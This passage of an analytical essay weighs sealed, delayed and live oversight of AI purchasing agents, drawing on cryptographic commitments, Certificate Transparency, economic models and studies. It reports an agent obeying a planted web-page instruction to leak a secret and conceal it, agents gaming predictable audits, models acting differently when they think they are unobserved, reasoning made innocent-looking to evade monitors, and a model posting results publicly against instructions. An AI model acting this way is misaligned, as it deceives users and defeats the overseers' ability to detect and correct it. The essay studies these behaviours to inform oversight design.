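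The order also has an overseer, a judge, who reads the agency's request before any company hands over data. The delay applies only to the public. The proposal is therefore weak support for sealing an agent's actions from everyone who could stop them.

Even a sealed entry reveals some information. In a district with little crime, a gang might change its behaviour if it learned that the local judge had approved some kind of order. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges could post through a higher court or sign as an unnamed member of a group of judges.

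### Proving that two sealed records match

The agency has to convince the public that its request matches the judge's order without opening either. Suppose both have committed to a suspect's email address m, using the Pedersen commitments described earlier:

C₁ = g^m h^r₁ and C₂ = g^m h^r₂

Dividing the first by the second cancels the address and leaves D = h^(r₁ − r₂). If the addresses differed, a power of g would remain, and the agency could not find a way to write D as a power of h. The agency can therefore prove that the addresses match by showing that it knows r₁ − r₂. It chose r₂ itself, and the judge can include r₁ in the sealed order.

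1. The agency picks a random number k and sends A = h^k.
2. The checker replies with a random number c.
3. The agency sends z = k + c(r₁ − r₂).
4. The checker accepts if h^z = A × D^c.

An honest agency always passes, because both sides equal h^(k + c(r₁ − r₂)). A dishonest one can prepare an A that works for one value of c but not for two, since two correct answers with the same A would be enough to calculate the exponent. If c has 2^128 possible values, the dishonest agency has almost no chance of guessing the right one. The checker can't work out r₁ − r₂ from z, because the random k masks it. This kind of proof is called zero-knowledge because it establishes one fact and reveals nothing else. With a public log, nobody is there to choose c, so the agency can compute it as a hash of A and the two commitments.

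Frankle and colleagues used SHA-256 commitments, which don't cancel this way, so they relied on SNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that can in principle cover any rule a computer can check. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking that two commitments matched took a few milliseconds.

A proof that identifies the matching order may reveal which judge approved the request and when. To avoid this, the prototype could also prove that a request matched one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which one. Checking such a proof took about a third of a second.

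The setup for SNARKs of this type uses random numbers, and anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, run the setup together. The proofs then remain sound as long as at least one participant destroys its random numbers.

### Totals from sealed records

Proofs about single requests don't show how much surveillance there is overall. To measure that, each judge takes a number, such as how many orders they issued for Google data, and splits it into twelve random-looking shares that add up to it. The judge then sends one share to each of the twelve federal appeals courts in the scheme.

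For example, with three courts and arithmetic modulo 100, a judge with 7 orders might send the courts 62, 31 and 14, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. A judge with 5 orders might send 18, 90 and 97. Each court adds the two numbers it received, modulo 100, and the results are 80, 21 and 11. These add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100, which is the total number of orders. No court learns either judge's number, and two courts that worked together would still lack the third share.

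In the tests, the twelve-court method added up numbers from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. Having all the judges compute the total jointly took almost eight minutes with 300 judges. Counting how many judges had passed some threshold was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests. These were simulations with random data on one 16-core computer, and the 20-second figure excludes the time judges take to send in their shares. Still, official surveillance statistics appear once or twice a year, so the method is easily fast enough.

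Publishing totals more often would weaken secrecy. If the pump manufacturer reported its agent's total spending after every purchase, the auditor could subtract each total from the next to get the price. Frankle and colleagues warn of a similar problem when observers can compare frequent statistics with the timing of particular investigations.

### Publication by a deadline

The surveillance system is a prototype. Certificate Transparency, an append-only log system, is in daily use, but its entries are public and its delay is unrelated to secrecy.

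A certificate is a signed file that a browser uses to check that it has reached the real example.com and not an impostor. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates. In 2011 hackers broke into one such authority, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a way to make fraudulent certificates visible by publicly logging all certificates.

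When an authority submits a certificate, the log must immediately return a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the certificate to the public log within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. The certificate can be used right away. If it is still missing from the log after the deadline, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke its promise. Many browsers reject certificates that don't come with timestamps from at least two logs, so authorities have a strong reason to submit their certificates.

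Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, which governs the logs that Chrome recognises, limits the delay to a minute for newer logs. The limit for older logs appears to be 24 hours, based on a rule about outages in an unofficial copy of Google's *log policy*. Google also checks whether log operators keep their promises. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) lists near-real-time tests of whether certificates have reached the logs.

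The same device could work for an agent's sealed records. If suppliers refused any bid without a signed receipt from a log, the pump agent could not easily act without leaving a record. The receipt could also state a deadline for making the bid readable, so that a missed deadline would be as easy to prove as a missing certificate.

But publishing something by a deadline doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address the internet company Cloudflare uses for a service that millions of devices rely on to look up websites. Cloudflare had not authorized any of them. Fina later said it had entered the wrong address while running internal tests.

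Fina submitted the certificates to the public logs, but the first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate, according to the timeline in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports sent to its vulnerability programme, and started to investigate only after a message appeared on a public mailing list on 3 September. Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) listed three certificates that were still valid that day.

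Few companies were in a better position to notice than Cloudflare, which operates logs itself and runs a monitor that warns customers about certificates they didn't order. But the monitor failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many certificates to review by hand, and had left alerts off for some of its domains because the alerts produced so much noise.

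The response was quick once people noticed the certificates. Within about nine hours of Cloudflare declaring an incident, Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, was blocking the certificates it knew of, and Fina had revoked the last one in under 19 hours. By then, one of them had been in force for more than three months. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

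An auditor who receives a year's worth of pump bids in one morning is in much the same position as Cloudflare's staff. Opening the bids in smaller batches may help.

### Showing the overseer part of an action

An overseer can also receive some details of an action immediately and the rest later. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes a commercial system, in private pilots, that sorts the details of each action into three groups. Some go unchanged to the system that approves actions, others go only in a reduced form, and the rest never leave the customer's own software.

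In the paper's example, an agent asks to email Jane.Doe@Customer.COM with the subject "patient 778812 discharge summary" and two attachments. The customer's software first hashes all the details together. It then passes on the domain customer.com, the size of the message and the number of attachments, but not the name or subject line. This is enough to enforce a rule against emailing certain organisations. The hash goes into a permanent log, so an auditor who later receives the full details can check them against it. Because the software computes the hash before removing anything, the company can change what it passes on without invalidating old entries.

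However, the formula for this hash leaves out the random value that a commitment needs to hide its contents. If the email had no attachments, someone who knew everything in it except the six-digit patient number could find the number by guessing.

Records with reduced detail can also reveal more than intended. A call to a specialist medical service reveals something about the patient even if the software removes every identifier. An early version of one filter for removing identifiers from file locations let through "patient-record-778812" because it only recognised identifiers that stood alone. The developers now delete the last part of the location instead of trying to clean it.

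Disclosure can also widen without anyone noticing. If an administrator moves the subject line into the first group, the subject line of every later email goes into a log from which it cannot be deleted. No rule has changed and no request fails, so nothing alerts the customer. The developers address this with an optional limit in the customer's software, which can reduce what the system receives but never increase it. The limit is off by default, and they have no evidence on how many customers would use it.

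### Recording the overseer's own access

An auditor may need to open confidential records before the delay ends in an emergency, but can also use that power out of curiosity or to help a rival. One safeguard is to log each early access and show the log to whoever the information concerns.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that applies this to AI services. The model and the agent run in a hardware-protected environment that hides the user's data from the company providing the service. Sometimes data has to leave that environment, either because the agent needs to use a website or because the provider needs information for safety monitoring. Before releasing the data, the software must write the exact contents, the recipient and a reason into a tamper-evident log that the user can read, and wait for the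 log to confirm the entry. The provider can still oversee the agent, but the log records any data it receives to do so.

The system adds little delay. On 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify, the average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. Running the model took far longer than everything else, so the 43 milliseconds per log entry would make up a larger share of the total with a faster model. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services had a matching log entry. The agent solved only 13% of the tasks, with or without the log.

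In a demonstration with invented data, a user gives the agent a confidential reference number, tells it not to share the number, and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a planted instruction to send the number to another address and not to mention doing so. The agent obeys, and its reply to the user contains only the opening hours. The log doesn't prevent the leak, but the user can find the full request there, including the number.

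The design assumes that the provider will avoid anything users could detect. This is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, as long as some of its users check. The reason recorded for the leak was also no help, since it was only that the software was executing a tool the model had selected.

### What a proof about a sealed record cannot show

Sealing an agent's records hides misconduct as effectively as it hides confidential information. If the pump manufacturer's records are sealed for a month, its agent could overspend on every purchase that month without its overseers seeing it.

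An auditor doesn't need to read a record to check it. Frankle and colleagues' method would have made the Brooklyn prosecutor's alleged forgeries much harder, because she would have needed either an order that a judge had committed to or help from the company holding the data.

They also mention that proofs could cover comparisons such as "less than". The manufacturer could attach to each sealed bid a proof that it is no more than $50,000. No such proof exists for a bid of $56,000, so payment software that required one would reject the bid before it took effect, and the auditor could confirm this without seeing a price. Penalties can also apply before the records are opened. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose a scheme in which an organisation can owe fees for violations recorded in its sealed files while the files stay private. The organisation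 can also prove that it has followed rules that are themselves secret.

This is a good reply for any written rule that a program can check from the record. But the record may not match what happened. Frankle and colleagues concede that an agency and a company could collude to post nothing, or to post consistent lies.

A harm that nobody foresaw can go unnoticed even in a complete and truthful record. The pump agent might stay under $50,000, buy exactly 200 pumps from an approved supplier, and mention while haggling that the factory will have to close without them. The manufacturer could prove that the agent had followed all three rules, but to prove that the agent had done no harm, the manufacturer would need a definition of harm that a computer could apply to the record and that covered harms nobody had thought of yet.

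Proofs of compliance would also have missed the problems in the cases above. In the café demonstration, the agent used a permitted tool and the software logged the request before sending it, so a proof that both rules were followed would have passed. Only the contents of the request showed that something was wrong. Certificate logs must check that each entry has a valid chain of signatures. Fina's certificates had one, but they lacked Cloudflare's permission, which no log contained. If the developers of the email system had been able to prove that their software applied its filters correctly, the proof would have covered the faulty filter too.

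Totals have a similar limitation. They can reveal a pattern, such as one court approving far more orders than the rest, but one disastrous order among 27,850 would not stand out.

The manufacturer might provide a broader check by having an AI model read each sealed record for anything suspicious, and proving that it had run the model. The auditor would still learn only the model's assessment. The proof could also require a lot of computation, which is partly why the developers of the email system held back from proving even its simple text filters. Shiina and colleagues describe a related approach, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which reviews conversations automatically and passes on only limited, predefined safety signals. They note that repeated reviews may still disclose more in total, and that investigating rare failures may require more context.

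CORDE lets the provider ask questions without writing rules for them in advance. After the café leak, the provider gave an investigating agent inside the protected environment a summary of the incident with the secret number removed. The agent read the saved conversation, traced the leak to the instruction on the web page, and reported this without revealing the number. However, the provider must trust the agent's account of the conversation. The investigation also began with a user report, which in the demonstration came from a script written to look for a particular entry.

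## The case for delay to keep the overseer from influencing the agent

Letting an auditor read the pump agent's bids as it makes them could distort the agent's judgment as well as cause a leak. The auditor may object to every unusual bid until the agent makes only the bids that the auditor would have made. Even if the auditor says nothing, the agent may start to choose bids that look sensible over bids that work. Some people favour a delay to protect the agent from both pressures.

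A sealed record stops the objections, but the agent may still bid to look good to the auditor, who will eventually read the bids. Economists have studied this or very similar behavior in people.

### Seeing a choice before its result

Prat separates this worry from the fear of leaks, which he calls the third-party rationale for secrecy. He asks whether an employer can lose by watching an expert even if nobody else learns what the employer sees. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that extra information never hurts an employer who can base the contract on everything it observes. But in Prat's model, the employer can't tie pay to results, and the expert cares only about the employer's opinion of the expert's ability.

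Suppose a human buyer at the pump manufacturer must either order now or wait a month. Prices have a 60% chance of rising, which would make ordering now the right choice. Half of all buyers are able and always read the market correctly, while the other half read it correctly 70% of the time. Nobody, including the buyer, knows which kind a given buyer is.

A buyer who follows their own reading is right 85% of the time on average, and one who always orders is right 60% of the time. The manufacturer therefore wants buyers to follow their readings. Suppose it expects them to, but sees only whether they ordered. Able buyers order in 60% of cases, and weak buyers in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. Since the two kinds are equally common,

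P(able | orders) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.54) ≈ 0.53

P(able | waits) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.46) ≈ 0.47

A buyer whose reading indicates that prices will fall should wait, because the reading has a 79% chance of being right. But waiting lowers their reputation from 0.53 to 0.47, and being right won't help them because the manufacturer won't find out. The buyer therefore orders, as does everyone else in the same position. The manufacturer gets the right decision 60% of the time instead of 85%, and it can no longer tell able buyers from weak ones because they all order.

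The incentive reverses if the manufacturer also learns what happened to prices. A buyer who was right is able with probability 1 / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.59. A buyer who was wrong has a reputation of 0, because able buyers never err. A buyer who expects prices to fall now expects an average reputation of 0.79 × 0.59 ≈ 0.47 from waiting and 0.21 × 0.59 ≈ 0.12 from ordering, so they wait even though the manufacturer can see their choice.

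Prat concludes that an employer shouldn't see an action, or even the intention to take it, before seeing its consequences. He finds some support in freedom-of-information law. All thirty or so countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. In Sweden, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it.

On this argument, the auditor should open the pump agent's bids only when it can also see how they turned out, which may be after the bids stop being sensitive. The bids lose their value to the rival once the deal closes, but the manufacturer may need to use the pumps for a year to learn whether they were a good buy. The agent could make hundreds of other purchases in that time, so the auditor might have to settle for an early sign, such as how the price compares with the market a month later.

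### When seeing the result is not enough

In another of Prat's examples, watching does harm even when the employer knows the result. In terms of the buyers, prices are now equally likely to rise or fall. Able buyers always recognise a coming rise, but when prices are about to fall they do no better than a coin toss. Weak buyers always do no better than a coin toss. If all of them followed their readings, the manufacturer would form these estimates of the chance that a buyer is able:

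| Buyer's choice | Prices rise | Prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Waits | 0 | 0.50 |

Ordering is never worse for a buyer's reputation than waiting, and it is much better if prices rise. Buyers therefore order even when their reading points to a fall, although such readings are right two times in three. As a result, their decisions are right half the time, compared with 62.5% if they followed their readings. They would follow them if the manufacturer could see only whether each decision was right, and not the decision itself. A right decision would then give a buyer a reputation of 0.60, and a wrong one 0.40.

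A delay doesn't solve this problem, because once the record opens, the manufacturer sees both the choice and the result, and that combination makes buyers conform. The record would have to stay closed until the manufacturer had finished judging the buyer, and perhaps permanently. But this is a special case, because the problem arises when ability shows almost entirely in one situation. In this example, the problem disappears once able buyers are also right at least 75% of the time when prices fall.

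A promise not to look is also hard to keep. Prat points out that the employer gains most from looking afterwards in the very cases where it should have committed not to look. The cryptography is therefore useful even where leaks aren't a concern. A manufacturer that holds the key itself can change its mind and look early, but it can't make a drand round arrive sooner. The buyer knows this and so has better reason to believe the promise.

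The argument also depends on the expert knowing something useful. If buyers' readings were right only 55% of the time, the manufacturer would be better off with buyers who ignored them and always ordered. The pump agent's $56,000 bid came from an error rather than private insight, so nothing would have been lost if an auditor had persuaded the agent not to make it.

Evidence from practice is suggestive at best. Prat cites a study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, which found that US pension funds earned lower returns on their shares than mutual funds did. This is surprising because professionals with large stakes monitor pension funds, while mutual funds belong to small investors who mostly look at the yearly return. One of the study's explanations is that pension fund managers have to explain their strategies to their clients, but the two kinds of fund also differ in many other ways.

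### The Federal Reserve's five-year delay

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. From the 1970s its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

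The members hadn't chosen the change and most hadn't expected it, so Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, treated it as a natural experiment. They studied what the 19 members serving at the time said between 1989 and 1997. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model to sort each member's remarks into 40 topics.

Each meeting had two main parts. Members first gave views on the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. Greenspan then proposed a policy, and they responded largely without preparation. After 1993 the policy discussion became less of a conversation. The average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

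These averages may partly reflect other changes, such as shifts in the economy or the Fed's light editing of later transcripts. To isolate the effect of reputation, Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of experience. Someone who has spent decades at the Fed has less need to prove themselves, so publication should affect newcomers more. The table compares members who differ by 20 years of experience. Each figure is the extra change in the newcomer's behaviour, as a percentage of the committee's average before publication.

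| Part of the meeting | Measure | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers cited | +48% |
| Economy | Share of time on data | +24% |
| Policy | Numbers cited | +78% |
| Policy | Statements made | −34% |
| Policy | Questions asked | −52% |
| Policy | Estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have studied more beforehand. In the prepared part, they raised a wider range of topics than their experienced colleagues. Economists call this a discipline effect. But after Greenspan had stated his position, the newcomers spoke less, kept to a narrower set of topics and disagreed less, as Prat's model would predict. The researchers found no similar pattern when they repeated the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990.

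To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues scored each member's influence by how much other members, especially influential ones, went on to talk about the same topics. Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan's topics at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

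That is a reasonable conclusion about how much information newcomers contributed, but the study doesn't assess whether taking up a colleague's topics led to a better interest rate.

The study also compares secrecy with a five-year delay, not a delay with live broadcasts. FOMC members prepared better when they knew their words would be read five years later, which gives some support to people who favour sealed records. An agent's overseers might get the same benefit without reading anything live. But the prospect of those readers also made newcomers more timid. If five years was too short to relieve the pressure to conform, there is little reason to expect that nine days would. Live broadcasts might well have been worse, since viewers would have judged members before the results of their advice were known, but nobody has tested this on the FOMC.

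### Delaying the response

An agent that deals with the same company many times has another reason to give a false impression. Suppose the pump agent reports each week whether supplies are tight, and the manufacturer uses the reports to set the agent's future budgets. An agent that likes large budgets might report a shortage that doesn't exist.

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) presents a method for a company in this position. The agent knows the company's full method, while the company doesn't know the agent's preferences and can't see all of its actions. As part of this method, the company ignores what happens in each round until a set number of rounds, ℓ, have passed. In the meantime, it can keep its current budget rule or follow a dummy rule that doesn't depend on anything the agent does.

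This works because the agent discounts the future. If its weekly discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent values a reward next week at 90% of the same reward today, and a reward 22 weeks away at 0.9^22, or about 10%. If a lie brings a reward only after a long delay, that reward may be worth less to the agent than what it loses immediately by, say, buying pumps at the wrong time. The agent then behaves almost as if it were short-sighted, and its reports become easier to trust.

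A tenth may sound small enough to ignore, but a lie could affect every round after the delay and not just one. If no reward in a single round is larger than B in either direction, the most the agent can gain from a lie is

2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ℓ = 22, this limit is about 2B, the difference between the best and worst possible results of a round, so a delay of 22 rounds guarantees nothing. The limit falls below a tenth of B after 51 rounds. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, that takes 757 rounds, or more than 14 years of weekly reports. If the agent did not discount the future at all, no delay would be long enough.

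Despite its drawbacks, delay can still be worthwhile over thousands of rounds. With this delay and several other techniques, the company's total loss, compared with the best it could do against a short-sighted agent, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

However, the method only requires the company to avoid acting on the reports, so the manufacturer's auditor could read every report immediately, as long as the budget rule stayed the same. A seal might help convince the agent that the company was waiting, but so might a rule fixed in the payment software.

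Acting late may also weaken deterrence. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It suggests that agents that watched others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk, and that deterrence would erode unless detection was sometimes real and visible. The paper's model does not include learning, so this is a conjecture, though a plausible one. If the pump agent's first overspend has no consequences for two months, other agents that share its messages may conclude that overspending carries little risk.

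### Auditing at random

An auditor with little time can check a random sample of an agent's actions. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) credits a working paper by Gans and Holden with showing that random oversight deters an agent only if the agent can't learn of it before acting.

Deterrence depends on the same secrecy. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by cutting a corner and loses 100 if an auditor finds out. If the auditor checks one purchase in five, the average penalty for cutting the corner is 20 points, more than the gain. But an agent that knew which purchases the auditor would check could behave well on those and cut corners on the rest, and the auditor would find no violations. Zhu and colleagues simulated this worst case with an agent that knew which of 500 runs the auditor would check. It attempted a violation in 79.2% of the runs, but the violation rate estimated from the checked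 runs was zero. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for AI agents that work for the same person over a long time, randomizes its checks because "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent".

A commitment makes it easy to keep the agent from knowing which bids the auditor will check. The manufacturer's software commits to every bid before the auditor draws lots to decide which ones to open. The auditor could take its random numbers from a later drand round, so that neither side could rig the sample. Most of the bids would stay confidential, and the method would work as long as the records survived and the manufacturer could open them.

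The auditor need only draw the sample after the agent has acted, even a minute later, and can then read it at any time. This is a good argument for finalizing the record before choosing what to read, but not for keeping the whole record sealed for a month. Random auditing also deters only agents that fear the penalty.

### Whether AI agents care who is watching

There is evidence that AI models respond to observation. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to AI misbehaviour, notes that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was more candid when told it was unobserved. In 12 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

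*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a more practical form of the problem. A company may want to know how a new approval gate, a program that blocks risky actions, would change an agent's behaviour. It can estimate this from records of the agent working without the gate, assuming the agent doesn't anticipate the change. In tests in an isolated computing environment, these predictions failed when the agent knew about the gate from its instructions, because the agent can change its behaviour before the gate has blocked anything.

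These results don't establish that AI agents conform as Prat's buyers do. Agents might be more careful when observed, which would be a reason to observe them. Observation could even make them conform less. Hansen and colleagues describe models in which experts who know their own ability take unusual positions to look confident.

This evidence also has the same gap as the Federal Reserve study. An agent that believes nobody is watching is in a different position from one that expects an auditor to read its record in thirty days. An honest operator of a sealed system would have to let the agent expect the audit. A useful experiment would give the same purchasing task to three groups of agents, telling one group that an auditor will read its bids immediately, another that an auditor will read them in thirty days, and the third that no auditor will ever read them. If the agents that expected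 a reader in thirty days behaved like those that expected one immediately, the delay would not be making them more independent.

Live refusals affect an agent whether or not it cares about anyone's opinion. Some of the gates that Zhao and colleagues tested refuse an action and let the agent try again. The researchers couldn't tell from the records of 7,200 ungated runs whether either of two such gates was safe enough, because no record showed what the agent would do after a refusal. They had to rerun the blocked cases from saved states. It is also hard to infer an agent's ungated behavior from gated runs. If an auditor has been refusing the pump agent's bids all month, the manufacturer can't easily tell what the agent would have bid without the auditor. The manufacturer could find out by sealing the bids for a month, but nobody could stop a bad one during that time.

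### Training in place of a career

Prat's buyer conforms to protect a reputation, but a trained model may not have one, since it draws no salary and can't look for a better job. *Deviant Machines* argues that economic models of employers and agents fit AI poorly because they require the agent to have a utility function, a consistent set of goals that it acts to satisfy. Classical deterrence also depends on the agent anticipating punishment, and none of the incidents the paper compares shows this.

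A designer could try to give an agent something to lose. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, the system tells the agent its pay, tenure and role, and promotes or demotes it based on its audited record. The paper requires software outside the agent to enforce its level of authority, because a line in the agent's instructions is not enough. But if an agent really cared about promotion, it would have the problem Prat describes, where reviewers who see an agent's choices before the results give it a reason to make conventional ones.

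Even then, reputation might matter less for AI agents than it does for people. At the Federal Reserve, the pressure was weaker for members with a long record. One AI model may make more purchases in a week than a human buyer makes in a career, so its owner could soon have a good estimate of its ability. One odd bid would hardly change that estimate. A new version of the model would have to build a new record.

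Training can make an agent conform even if it has no ambition. If people grade the pump agent's practice bids before anyone knows how they turned out, and mark down the ones that look strange, training on those grades will favour ordinary bids. Prat discusses a similar model by Canice Prendergast, in which an employer pays an employee according to the employee's report. The employee has some idea of what the employer already believes, and shades the report towards it. A fixed wage makes the employee honest, but also removes any reason to work hard.

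The remedy in training is to grade bids after the results are in, which delays the grader's judgment but doesn't require sealing anything. What the grades penalize also matters. *Deviant Machines* warns that punishing a model through training may teach it evasion, unless developers keep the signals they penalize separate from the signals they monitor. For example, if auditors read the agent's written reasoning to catch misconduct and developers also penalize suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave as before. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders change how they offend instead of stopping.

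Delay does little to keep monitoring separate from training. An auditor could read the model's reasoning live without teaching the model anything, as long as nobody trained on the findings. If the developer seals the reasoning for thirty days and then penalizes it in training, the model may still learn to evade detection. This can happen even if the model discounts distant penalties, because training changes the model directly.

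The businesses that sell AI agents do have reputations. If customers see and judge every bid before the deal closes, a vendor has good reason to tune its agent towards bids that look normal, even if stranger ones would save the customers money. Prat's argument then applies to the vendor's staff, whatever the agent's own goals are. A vendor that expected customers to judge its agent on a year's results, and to see the bids only with those results, would have less reason to favour conventional bids.

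The manufacturer can also hide the monitoring from the agent, which the Federal Reserve could not do once its committee's members knew about the transcripts. An AI agent has only the information in its training and inputs, so software can copy each bid to the auditor without giving the agent any sign of it. The agent may still infer that someone is watching if the auditor keeps refusing its bids. To avoid this, and to keep the auditor from running the negotiation, the manufacturer could let the auditor read everything live but intervene only on fixed grounds, such as a bid above $50,000. If the auditor could keep up with the bids, it would catch the $56,000 one, and the agent would make its other choices alone.

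## The case for watching agents as they act

An auditor who reads the pump agent's bids live can stop the $56,000 one, and people who favour real-time monitoring think that ability matters more than anything a delay might protect. A person decides whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent places the order itself. Partnership on AI argues in its report on real-time failure detection that an agent's actions directly cause incidents, so monitoring should focus on the moments when it acts.

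Agents are also increasingly using tools that directly change something, such as by editing files, running code or moving money. According to Srikumar and her co-author Vinh Nguyen, these made up 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

Some actions cannot be undone even if someone notices them quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had instructions to report its programming contest results only on Slack but also posted them on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen the model's new method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This leak did little harm, but a leaked secret bid would have been just as hard to take back.

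### Deciding how closely to watch

In Partnership on AI's framework, the level of monitoring depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do.

| Factor | Calls for closer monitoring | Calls for less | The pump agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles financial or health matters, can create legal liability, can alter critical code | Schedules meetings, summarises text | High, because a bid can bind the company |
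| Reversibility | Moves money, deletes data, sends messages | Works in a test environment | Low once the right to cancel runs out |
| Affordances | Chooses and combines tools freely, remembers earlier sessions, plans at length | Follows set steps with set tools | Moderate, if it can only negotiate and pay |

What an agent is able to do affects how its failures look. The designers of an agent with fixed steps can list most of the ways it might fail. But if an agent chooses its own tools, a small early mistake can lead to a series of actions that each look reasonable.

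No single check catches everything, so the report recommends checks before an action, during it, and across several steps. Software could compare the pump agent's bid with the $50,000 limit before the agent submits it. During a payment, the software could confirm that the account belongs to the supplier. A check across the whole negotiation could detect that the agent had raised its bid by $4,000 and then by $8,000 when the rival hadn't made a new offer.

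Chan and colleagues made an earlier, more cautious case in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They assess real-time monitoring alongside activity logs and identifiers for agents, and ask for more research before anyone requires these measures. They note that a live monitor has to decide immediately, so it can find only problems it can recognise on the spot. Live monitoring therefore suits clear rules, such as spending caps, forbidden tools and bans on sharing sensitive data. Some harm appears only after an agent has finished its work, and tracing it requires logs kept after the agent stops running. An agent may also start other agents, which could keep running after an overseer has stopped the first one. In 2024, Chan and colleagues knew of no way to detect this.

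### Monitoring and privacy

A program could check each bid live without keeping a copy, which weakens the argument for delaying disclosure to protect confidentiality. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud companies already sold language models to business customers on similar terms, monitoring for abuse without keeping logs, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

For a manufacturer worried about leaks, live monitoring that keeps no record could be safer than a sealed record, which a thief could copy and open later. But if the monitor misses something, nobody has a record to investigate. The manufacturer could avoid this problem by having a program check each bid before the software seals it.

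Live monitoring also creates privacy problems. Chan and colleagues worry that as people delegate more of their affairs to agents, information about the agents will amount to information about the people. Agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through the few companies that run them. Governments or those companies could abuse this access. Extending monitoring to the firms that rent out computing power would make the problem worse, since a few of them dominate the market.

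Chan and colleagues propose collecting less data about less risky activities, and suggest that users or their representatives could control the records through a trust. Users could also ask for a person to review a monitor's decision to stop their agent. These limits are sensible, but whoever runs the monitor still decides what it looks for, which was also what worried critics of Apple's list of images. Abuse is also harder for outsiders to detect if the monitor keeps no records.

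### The value of being asked first

An agent may know something about its own action that no outside monitor can see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies when it helps for the agent to ask a person before acting.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors can tell whether the shelf's bracket is sound, but its human operator can't. The operator knows how much she minds accidents, but the robot doesn't. They make their choices at the same moment:

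- The robot either acts or asks.
- The operator either trusts the robot or decides to oversee it.

If the robot acts, the operator's choice makes no difference, because she can't override an action the robot has already taken. She can stop the grasp only if the robot asks and she has chosen to oversee.

With a sound bracket, the grasp is worth 430 points on average to an operator who minds accidents. With a broken one it is worth −840, mainly because the whole stack will probably topple. Stopping the grasp is worth 0. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is broken, so she values the grasp at

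0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49

This is better than 0, so she trusts the robot. The robot can see that the bracket is broken, but it knows she would let the grasp go ahead. Asking would lose 100 points and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask. The stack falls even though the robot and the operator want the same outcome.

The accident becomes avoidable if both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. A request now tells the operator that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot thinks there is an even chance that its operator is someone who minds accidents. Compared with never asking, the arrangement therefore gains an average of

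0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

points per grasp. The operator has to respond to the request when it arrives, however. Tong also considers an operator who takes a request into account only from the next round onwards, and in that case the first dangerous grasp goes ahead.

The operator can also learn without any requests. A broken bracket leads to a dropped item or a toppled stack 90% of the time, and a sound one never does, so she can usually learn what she needs to know from a single accident. After-the-fact review works this way, but she learns only after the accident has happened.

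In this model, being asked first is valuable because the operator learns something from the request. If the robot asked before every grasp, she would learn nothing from a request, so she would still value the grasp at 49 and approve it, and each request would carry a 100-point penalty.

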